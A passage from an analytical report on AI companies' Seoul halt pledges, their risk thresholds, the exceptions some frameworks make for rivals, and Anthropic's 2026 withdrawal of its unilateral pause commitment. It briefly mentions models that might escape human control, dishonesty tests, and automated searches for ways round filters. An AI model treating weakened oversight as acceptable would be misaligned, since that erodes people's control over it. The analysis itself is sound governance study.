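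The thresholds are hard to compare and check because there is too little evidence. Researchers can count cyberattacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to compare an estimate with. No single biological test covers the whole process, has been validated by outsiders and is still difficult for the best models. Anthropic's trials come closest. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of 2, but Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small, and nobody outside the company can repeat the trials.

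Anterola and colleagues therefore describe only what a future threshold might look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The model would reach the threshold if the overall chance of success rose by more than a set factor, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulation's results. Most of the increase would have to come from the stages that are now hardest: obtaining materials, preparing the weapon and delivering it.

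Automated AI research has no obvious victims to count, so the proposal uses the speed of AI progress instead. A model reaches the threshold if AI progress runs at least five times as fast as normal for at least three months. This reconciles OpenAI's threshold with Anthropic's, because both then imply one extra year of progress. Five times the normal rate for a quarter of a year adds (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1 year, and twice the normal rate for a year adds (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 year.

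Anterola and colleagues measure progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, and 134 days later Mythos Preview scored 161, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's earlier models had improved by 16.4 points a year, so progress sped up by a factor of 2.66. That is well short of the shared minimum of 5 but above the doubling in Anthropic's own policy, which suggests the shared minimum is lenient, although Anthropic's policy also requires automation to be a plausible cause.

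This is the easiest of the three thresholds to calculate, but outsiders would depend on the company for the data. The scores came from a chart Anthropic published, using benchmarks it selected. The dates are release dates, which a company can choose. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview 134 days later, the ratio would have fallen to 1.33 without any change in the model. Anterola and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that external audits may be necessary.

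### The governments' promise of common thresholds

At Seoul, the ministers of 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on common thresholds themselves. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) expressed only an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. It listed factors that might matter, such as a model's capabilities, its safeguards and how many people it reaches, but gave no figures.

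The publicity went further than the ministers had. The UK government announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds", and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reported that they would agree on the thresholds collectively. The ministers' passages on thresholds do not call them shared, and a government can develop a proposal for consideration without adopting it.

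The plan seems to have produced little. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the Paris summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI in February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, and a British spokesperson complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance. Their refusal was a poor sign for agreement on a harder subject like thresholds, though it did not mean they had abandoned that work.

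In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues wrote that nobody had published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds of the kind the ministers described. In July, Anterola and colleagues still found a fragmented collection of company thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) describes intolerable-risk thresholds as an "emerging area" and mentions the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for clear and verifiable limits.

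Any common thresholds would need American support to matter much, since the United States is the home government of eleven of the twenty signatories.

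## What company frameworks say about stopping, and what rivals' conduct changes

Without common thresholds, the companies would not all have to stop at the same point. A company that stops alone may fall behind rivals that continue, so it matters whether the halt pledge binds the companies as a group or individually.

### Twenty separate promises

The wording in AGORA's copy suggests separate promises almost throughout. Each company publishes its own framework, consults its own home government, and decides in advance what to do if its own model reaches a threshold. The halt pledge also seems to be a separate promise by each company, though its wording is less clear. The organisations commit not to develop or deploy "a model or system at all", without the word "their", which could be read as a promise by the whole group that no member will build a model it cannot make safe. But the same sentence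 mentions "the thresholds", and the only thresholds in the document are the ones each company sets for itself. Cohere also has no power to promise anything about Google's models.

A halt at one company therefore creates no duty for any other. If OpenAI stopped training a model because it could not make the model safe, Google could release one with the same abilities the next day, as long as it estimated the risk to be below its own threshold. Google might not know about the halt, since OpenAI would not have to announce it. The commitments contain no provision for joint pauses like those proposed in *Coordinated Pausing*.

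The same independence means that no company can use another's conduct as an excuse. The pledge still binds the other twelve signatories even though eight never published a framework, and a company over its threshold may not wait for its rivals to stop first. The companies also promised to work toward sharing information and to contribute to best practice, but neither promise concerns stopping.

Separate thresholds also put no limit on the total risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the twenty companies sets its threshold at adding 10 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack, and each releases a model that adds 9 in 100,000. All twenty have kept the pledge, but together they have added about 180 in 100,000. A joint promise would have needed a shared limit and a way to divide it among the companies.

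### How many frameworks contain a stopping rule

In its December 2025 comparison of twelve company frameworks, METR found that all twelve contained internal or external accountability measures and described how the company would update the policy. Only nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

METR found that nine frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development, but only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for halting development, and Cohere had neither. At Seoul the companies promised not to "develop or deploy" models whose risks they could not mitigate, so by this count six of the twenty signatories had put both halves of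 the pledge into a framework, though Anthropic has since replaced its rule.

METR was also fairly generous. It counted NVIDIA for mentioning "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", though NVIDIA does not say when a pause would be necessary. It counted Google for listing examples of when a risk would be acceptable, though the list does not include the word "halt" or "pause".

### What the rules require

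The table sorts the rules of the eleven companies other than Anthropic, as METR quoted them in December 2025. xAI has published a new framework since then.

| Company | When the rule applies | What the company stops | Kind of rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | The model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Development | Firm halt |
| Microsoft | Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Development and deployment | Halt pending safeguards |
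| OpenAI | The model reaches High or Critical before adequate safeguards exist | Deployment at High, further development at Critical | Halt pending safeguards |
| G42 | G42 cannot achieve the required level of protection | Development if security falls short; it only has to restrict deployment if misuse safeguards do | Halt pending safeguards |
| Magic | Benchmark scores pass a limit before Magic's tests for dangerous capabilities are ready | Development | Halt pending tests |
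| Amazon | Safeguards fail for a model over a critical threshold | Deployment | Halt pending safeguards |
| Naver | Safeguards have not proved effective | Deployment | Halt pending safeguards, worded as "should" |
| xAI | The model does too badly on xAI's release tests | Deployment | Halt pending safeguards |
| Google | Google's reviewers do not find the risk acceptable | Deployment, and perhaps development | Discretionary review |
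| NVIDIA | "When necessary" | Development | Discretionary review |
| Cohere | No rule | Nothing | None |

Meta's wording is the closest to the halt pledge. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". At the lower, high threshold, the instruction is "Do not release". But Meta's detailed procedure includes a way to avoid stopping. Meta pauses development while it investigates whether any other barrier would keep the threat scenario from leading to catastrophe. If it finds one, it updates the framework with new scenarios and assesses the model again, which could put the model in a lower category. This may be the right result when the original scenario was unrealistic. Still, Meta would be changing the test after a model had failed it, when the alternative was a costly pause.

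Microsoft promises to stop both developing and deploying a model until its safeguards can keep the risk at medium, which is about as clear as a rule without numbers can be. Amazon likewise will not deploy a model until it has "identified and implemented" additional safeguards, but it makes no similar promise about training.

G42 restricts deployment if its safeguards against misuse are too weak, and pauses work on further capabilities if its security is too weak. Magic has an unusual rule that it halts development if a model's general benchmark scores pass a limit before the company has tests for dangerous capabilities. Its rule for a model that turns out to be dangerous is weaker, because it would delay or pause development only "in the worst case".

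xAI's rules are the easiest to apply. To deploy a model, the company requires it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Numbers do not make a rule strict, however. A model that was dishonest in 49% of cases would pass.

Google requires approval before any external release of a model that has reached one of its critical levels. If the level concerns AI research, approval is also required before large-scale internal use. What counts as acceptable risk is largely a matter of judgement. Under version 3.0 of its framework, Google could also deem the security of a model's weights acceptable if it judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks, whereas the Seoul pledge to halt makes no exception for benefits.

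The differences matter most for a company with good filters and poor security. Suppose its model is over every threshold, the filters stop nearly all misuse by customers, and nobody can make the weights safe from theft. Microsoft would have to pause both development and deployment, and G42 would have to pause development. Amazon could keep training the model but not release it. xAI's two release tests would not detect the problem, because they measure only the model's responses to users. Under the halt pledge, all four would have to stop if the risk of theft alone exceeded their thresholds.

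### Who decides at OpenAI

If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework instructs the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI could meet that condition before the safeguards are in place, although the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. When OpenAI wrote this in April 2025, it had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one. In August 2026 it was still planning the update and could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the framework as having committed the company to pause once a model reached the threshold, and OpenAI did pause some of its work.

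The Safety Advisory Group recommends measures that it tries to keep as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision, including whether to accept any residual risk, and a board committee oversees these decisions. So the chief executive, who would have to explain a long halt to investors, also decides whether the safeguards are good enough to avoid one.

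*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version, found the new structure more sensible than the old one. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is a good one and applies to most of the rules in the table, because a promise to stop until safeguards are adequate depends on how the company decides what is adequate.

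### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's framework has a section on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. It covers a case in which another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and does not protect it as well as OpenAI would. This could make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, and so limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

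- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The exception refers only to safeguards, but it could shorten a halt. Development stops only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, so lowering that standard would let development resume sooner.

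Some of the wording is strict. OpenAI should be able to confirm that a rival has published dangerous weights, because anyone can download and test them. Confirming that a rival has an unprotected model on its own servers would be much harder, so OpenAI could rarely use the exception on that ground. The duty to acknowledge a change also goes further than the Seoul Commitments, which let a company keep a halt secret.

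The third condition is weaker than it looks, because it ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the most careless developer. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 20%. OpenAI could let its figure fall to 25% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the first condition would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. If every company adopted the same exception, all the others could end up with safeguards only slightly better than the worst company's.

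Anterola and colleagues describe a similar race to the bottom that can happen without a written exception. If one company adopts a weak or unverifiable threshold, the others come under pressure to match it, and outsiders cannot easily tell that this is happening because the thresholds are not comparable. This is partly why Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds. Comparable measures would also make OpenAI's third condition more useful, since it is hard to show that one set of safeguards is more protective than another without a common test.

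OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary reviews. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. None of the three conditions appears there. OpenAI may intend them to apply, but as written, a rival's release could influence the decision without any public acknowledgement.

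OpenAI did not rely on the exception in its announcements about Astra. In *Path to Astra*, it argued that its safeguards were sufficient.

### Rivals in other companies' frameworks

Google has no exception as explicit as OpenAI's. In a passage that Anterola and colleagues quote, it says its framework would reduce risk effectively for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". By itself, this is a reason for every company to adopt protections like Google's, and it does not permit Google to drop its own. The claim is also mostly true, because if five companies have equally dangerous models and four protect theirs, attackers will use the fifth.

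Another provision in version 3.0 could let rivals' conduct lower the standard. A model that reaches a critical level should have the recommended level of security, but Google may also treat the model's security as adequate if it matches or exceeds that of "other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles". If these include rivals' models, Google could justify poor security by showing that security is poor across the industry. The phrase might refer only to other Google models, but the wording does not limit it to them.

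The word "uniquely" in Meta's critical threshold could have the same effect if a rival already offers an equally capable model. Meta would not have to confirm anything rigorously, tell the public or keep its safeguards better than the rival's. OpenAI's exception is therefore the most visible but may not be the most permissive. (Meta's high threshold, which forbids release, does not contain the word.)

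METR quotes no provision about rivals in the stopping rules of Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Magic, Naver, xAI or NVIDIA. Anthropic went further than any of these companies in 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

### Marginal risk as a reason to proceed

The argument from marginal risk is strongest for misuse, because an attacker needs only one source of help. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first unprotected model adds 50 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack, and that each further similar model adds only 5 in 100,000, since most attackers who want such help already have it. The threshold is again 10 in 100,000.

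The first company's model would add 50 to the risk, which is above the threshold of 10, so the company is not allowed to release it. If it releases the model anyway, each of the other four companies can argue that its own model would add only 5, which is below the threshold. With all five models on the market, the added risk is 50 + 4 × 5 = 70, seven times the threshold, and four of the five companies can claim to have respected it.

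The risk also would not fall by much if the first company withdrew its model. Four models would remain, and the added risk would be 50 + 3 × 5 = 65. Each company's model appears almost harmless only while the others stay available. OpenAI's three conditions do not require it to restore its safeguards once the careless rival has repaired or withdrawn its model. Adding that requirement as a fourth condition would be simple and valuable.

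OpenAI's and Google's biological thresholds use fixed baselines, so a rival's release cannot bring a model back below them. But once a model is over the threshold, OpenAI lets rivals affect how strong its safeguards must be. This reintroduces a shifting baseline when OpenAI decides whether to proceed.

The argument is much weaker for a model that might escape human control. A second uncontrolled model adds to the risk, whereas a second source of advice is redundant to an attacker. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%, nearly twice as high as with one. OpenAI's exception still covers all three of its categories, including AI self-improvement. The exception's first condition should rule out most such cases, if the company applies it properly.

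### Whether the exceptions fit paragraph IV

Paragraph IV makes no exception for what rivals do. Its only condition is whether mitigations can keep the risks below the thresholds. If they cannot, the company may not proceed "at all". METR had suggested an exception for rivals' conduct in September 2023, eight months before the companies signed, but neither the governments nor the companies put one into the text. OpenAI included its own version in a framework dated eleven months after Seoul.

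The wording of paragraph II also counts against the exceptions. The thresholds concern "severe risks posed by a model or system", which most naturally means the danger of that model, whatever else is on the market. An unprotected model is still dangerous if a rival already sells one. A promise to stop has little value if it lapses under competition, because competition is the main reason a company would want to break it.

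However, the companies have a lot of freedom in how they define a threshold. They may use "deployment contexts and/or other relevant risk factors", and the harm a release would do plainly depends in part on what attackers can already get elsewhere. A company could have defined its threshold by added risk from the start, and it would then not need an exception, because a model that added little risk would not cross the threshold. The preamble also lets companies change their approaches if they publicly explain why, which OpenAI's second condition would largely achieve.

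There is also a practical argument for OpenAI's exception. If a careful company withdraws its product while a careless one keeps selling, customers may switch to the less safe product. The careful company loses the income that pays for its safety research, and the public gains little. By this reasoning, an exception that keeps OpenAI safer than its worst rival could be better for the world than a strict rule that removes OpenAI from the market.

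This defence works only when the rival's conduct reduces the harm that a company's own release would add. Such an exception can fit paragraph IV if the company has defined its thresholds as added risk before a model reaches them. OpenAI has not quite done this, because its thresholds are fixed capabilities and the exception lets it lower the protection it requires after a rival has acted. If the original safeguards were needed to keep the risk tolerable, lowering them amounts to raising *T*, the level of risk OpenAI will tolerate. The commitments refer to "pre-defined" thresholds, though OpenAI could try to justify the change under the revision clause.

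Continuing on the grounds that a rival would otherwise win the race is harder to defend. METR suggested an exception of this kind in 2023. Continuing could conceivably be the right choice in an emergency, but the company would be developing a model whose risks it knew to be intolerable, which paragraph IV forbids. It would therefore be breaking the pledge, however the thresholds are read.

The difference matters most for development. A rival's published model may mean that another public release adds less harm, but it doesn't protect the weights on a company's own servers or keep an untrustworthy model under control. So even if OpenAI's exception is acceptable for releasing a High model, it gives little reason to continue developing a Critical one.

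### Attempts at a joint promise

By 2026 many people inside the companies were asking for a way to slow down together, which the Seoul Commitments had not provided. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the tools for slowing the whole frontier together do not yet exist. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement is further evidence that the Seoul promises were separate, since companies that had already promised one another to stop at a common point would hardly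 have needed it.

The companies' leaders followed on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Their proposals depended on collaboration and, to some extent, on government regulation, ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped that the leading companies could agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from the US and other democratic governments. He thought a "speed limit" on self-improving AI was one of the hardest things to agree with rival countries, and compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side with a deterrent.

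The Seoul halt pledge commits a company to stop even if nobody else does. Under a missile treaty, by contrast, each side accepts a limit because the other does, and would probably feel free to build more if the other cheated. The Seoul pledge is therefore harder to keep, but a company can act on it without waiting for an agreement with competitors or with China.

Six American signatories of the Seoul commitments, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, signed a White House accord on 29 September, making voluntary commitments to safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI called for combining "collective action among frontier labs" with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier, and said that concrete proposals for pacing would follow soon.

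Companies can take some steps without a joint agreement. Amodei committed Anthropic unilaterally to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, including offices and company laptops, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Altman also said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. The same applies to the halt pledge, since each company promised in 2024 to stop on its own if it could not make a model safe.

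## Anthropic's withdrawal of its unilateral pause commitment in 2026

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy promising to pause unilaterally, and it withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic recommends measures for all frontier developers to keep catastrophic risks low, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues mainly that the world may become less safe if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue.

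### The stopping rule from 2023 to 2025

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It allowed an exception for rivals' conduct only in an "extreme emergency", so a competitor with somewhat weaker safeguards would not have counted. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, quotes Anthropic's example of such an emergency, in which a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI would help to prevent it.

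Anthropic widened the exception in a footnote to version 2, from October 2024. The exception now only required another developer to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because its contribution to the risk would be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI adopted a similar exception six months later, but required its safeguards to stay better than the rival's.

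By February 2026, the pause commitment had been subject to this wide exception for sixteen months. The exception was easy to miss, because the executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic avoided a pause in this period partly by getting its safeguards ready. In May 2025 it activated its level 3 protections, which include filters that screen requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. But it also relaxed the standard that month. Level 3 security had previously had to withstand all insiders except highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state, but from 14 May it no longer had to withstand any sophisticated insider. Anthropic argued that misuse was more likely to come from many people getting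 round the filters than from theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That argument is reasonable, but a company will seldom have to pause if it can redefine adequate safeguards in the month it needs them.

### What replaced the rule

Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones only if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic used to require its more capable future models to have security that could stop state-backed attackers from stealing the weights. It now includes this standard, Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, only in its recommendations for the industry. Regardless of what its rivals do, Anthropic promises to maintain the level 3 protections it already has.

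Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It may conclude that the industry's models pose a high risk and still proceed, partly because its own models add relatively little. In that case it has to do four things:

- compare its capabilities and safeguards with its rivals'
- explain how the comparison affected its decision
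- describe the benefits of continuing
- list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some directors, must both approve. Anthropic would therefore have to explain itself more fully than OpenAI would under its exception. But Anthropic has not set a level of risk at which it must stop regardless of what its rivals do.

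Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, and only version 3.1, of 2 April, dealt with pausing. That version added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy did not require a pause. Anthropic called this a clarification because it was already free to pause. Every company has that freedom, so the addition restores little of the old promise.

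Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 mainly revised a weapons threshold. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Anthropic must now say so wherever it cuts something from a public Risk Report. However, it has to show the complete report to only 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before. The company relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out something important, so this change weakens one of the checks that replaced the stopping rule.

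### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Appendix A of the policy contains what remains of the promise to stop. It describes three scenarios, all of which depend on competitors' actions.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon | To have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
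| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that all rivals with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To reduce risk at least as much as these rivals do | Yes, until it does |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence shows that a rival has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

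The first two scenarios leave a large gap between them. Suppose Anthropic has two rivals with highly capable models, and only one can show that its model is safe. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it is not alone in the lead and its rivals do not all have strong safety measures. Anthropic cited this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy.

Missing information has the same effect, because both duties begin only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. The company admits that it will often lack enough information and have to use its judgement. The duty in the first scenario is also harder to start than to end, since it requires clear evidence but lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

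"Highly capable" is also a narrow term, referring only to the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help terrorists start a pandemic, but could not speed up research enough to meet that threshold, would trigger neither duty to delay.

Anthropic may already meet the first half of the first scenario. On 22 September 2026, the company reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. Zinner reports that it then told investors in a prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold. In November, it declared the threshold met on the basis of expected models. A model that Anthropic will "imminently develop" counts under Appendix A. But the company would also need clear evidence that neither OpenAI nor Google would soon have such a model, and it is hard to see where that evidence would come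 from.

### Whether stopping alone makes the world less safe

Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on the actions of all developers together. If one paused to improve its safeguards while others moved ahead without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. Anthropic admitted in February that this scenario had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

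Suppose, for illustration, that two developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96%. If one developer stops and the other's risk is unchanged, the total risk falls to 2%. Stopping therefore reduces the total risk unless it raises the other developer's risk to 3.96% or more, almost double its original level.

For that to happen, the rival would have to depend heavily on the developer that stopped. It might have been copying that developer's safeguards and safety research, and might become much more dangerous without them. It might attract that developer's customers and staff and use the extra money to move faster. Or governments might have been about to regulate the rival, but lose interest without a leading company arguing for regulation.

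There is some evidence for this kind of influence. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies have built similar filters for biological weapons. However, Anthropic had this influence while its pledge to pause was still in place. Its published research would also remain available during a pause.

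A pause by one developer could lower the risk a rival poses. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down without regulation. If competition makes developers hurry, a rival with one fewer competitor should have a little more time for safety.

The result also depends on how dangerous the developer that stops is. In the table, the rival's risk starts at 2% in every row.

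| Risk from the developer that may stop | Combined risk if both continue | How far the rival's risk must rise for stopping to backfire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 2.49% | Above 2.49%, about 1.2 times its original level |
| 2% | 3.96% | Above 3.96%, about 2 times |
| 10% | 11.8% | Above 11.8%, about 5.9 times |

Anthropic's argument is strongest in the first row, where a careful developer adds little risk and might do a lot of good by staying. But the halt pledge applies only when a developer cannot keep its own model's risk tolerable, which is closer to the last row. In that row, the rival would have to become almost six times as dangerous before stopping did more harm than good.

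Having more rivals helps Anthropic's case. If five developers each pose a 2% risk, the combined risk is 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%. If one stops, the combined risk falls to 7.8%, but it returns to 9.6% if the risk from each of the other four rises to only about 2.5%. But one company's absence probably affects each of four rivals less than it would affect a single one.

The calculations also assume that the risks are independent, which is more plausible for models that might escape human control than for misuse. If the risks of misuse overlapped completely, the combined risk from two developers would be 2% whether one or both continued. Stopping would then achieve nothing, and would do harm if it increased the rival's risk at all.

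A company could also halt without leaving the industry. The Seoul pledge applies to a particular model, so the company could keep selling its earlier models and move its researchers to work on safeguards. It might be able to bear this for a few months. Anthropic fears a much longer halt, because the strongest protections in its old policy might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND describes its highest level of security, designed to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". A company that had to wait until it could reach that level could fall years behind.

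Pausing unilaterally could do more harm than good in some circumstances, which is a reason to add an exception to the general commitment to pause, but Anthropic removed it instead.

### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 essay explained if-then commitments, later joined Anthropic and led the development of version 3. He argues that AI changes too fast for a company to know years in advance which promises will prove wise. In his view, a bad promise can force a company to spend heavily on measures that add little safety, which may turn people against safety policies altogether. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that things might be different with strong political will to treat AI like nuclear power.

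Karnofsky also thinks the old rule gave Anthropic a strong incentive to find that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had might have forced the company to stop work. This is the most persuasive part of his defence, because it applies to any company that judges its own models, however good its intentions. It is also a problem for the Seoul pledge, under which every signatory assesses its own models. But Anthropic could have addressed the problem by keeping the rule and letting someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

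By 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so the company could no longer argue strongly that their risks were low, but the results did not prove that the risks were high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Larger studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Karnofsky expects that a company pausing on such evidence would look alarmist and that some rivals would see its pause as an opportunity. He does not rule out a lone pause in future, but doubts that anyone can specify the right circumstances in advance.

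He prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable to the rule. Anthropic lists these goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and its record so far is good. In April 2026 it reported that it had launched long-shot security research projects and completed an internal report on data retention. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it then built an automated system for finding ways round its filters and compared the results with those of outside testers, who are paid for each weakness they find. It completed this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. But none of these goals required Anthropic to give up a release, so they don't show whether the Roadmap would constrain the company when safety and business conflict.

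### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund started out fairly negative about version 3 and became more positive as they studied it. As they see it, Anthropic had three options:

- It could keep the pause commitment and honour it, which by its own account would mean falling behind.
- It could keep the commitment but use the exception for rivals' conduct, which would encourage it to exaggerate how little risk its models added.
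- It could drop the commitment, explain why and introduce other measures.

They prefer the third, on the grounds that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company will not keep.

Their list leaves out a more limited promise, such as a pause of at most three months while the company warns governments and tries to get rivals to join. That would be much less burdensome than an indefinite halt. Williams and Freund do suggest other undemanding promises that Anthropic could have made, including minimum spending on the Roadmap's safety goals and board approval for models above a certain capability.

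They also see drawbacks to the withdrawal. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their own policies without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They point out that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and could have prompted governments to act, while a report in which Anthropic admits high risk but justifies deployment anyway would not have the same effect. They were less worried than some critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

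### Mowshowitz's criticism and the replies

Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change before it needed to break the old rule. But he complains that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes future cooperation harder, both among companies and with governments. He regards everything in the new policy as a statement of intent and objects to Anthropic's continued use of the word "committed".

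The dispute is partly about what Anthropic's staff had said about the policy. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and quoted the commitment from the policy. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic in advance. Hubinger replied that he had meant only that the policy set out the conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them. That is a fair account of the written policy, which Anthropic could always revise, but most people would understand a commitment to be more binding.

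Other employees conceded more. Drake Thomas considers version 3 an improvement but felt something like grief for the spirit of the original. He admitted that the early text and many staff statements, including some of his own, had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and he called this poor judgement. Sam Bowman said Anthropic had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be and was now working out which firm commitments would have the most influence. Habryka objected that a company cannot find this out by making firm commitments and then changing them.

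Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn. He told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on open reporting but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow slowly and never set off an alarm.

Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to use its rivals as an excuse to proceed with almost any model. He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if the company ever pauses for an extended period when doing so significantly hurts its own interests.

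### Whether version 3 is compatible with the halt pledge

Anthropic has not withdrawn from the Seoul Commitments. On its transparency page, last updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic explains how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. It cites the Seoul Commitments under several headings, including its Responsible Scaling Policy, but none of those entries mentions halting a model. "Working towards" is an odd description of a promise not to release something, though it is a reasonable one for a promise to improve safety testing.

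The policy and the pledge conflict when Anthropic cannot make a model safe and at least one rival is just as careless. The pledge forbids Anthropic to develop or deploy the model at all, while version 3 of the policy allows both if Anthropic reports the risk, justifies its decision and gets the necessary approvals. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms but add relatively little to the total, a provision it would need less if it intended to halt every such model.

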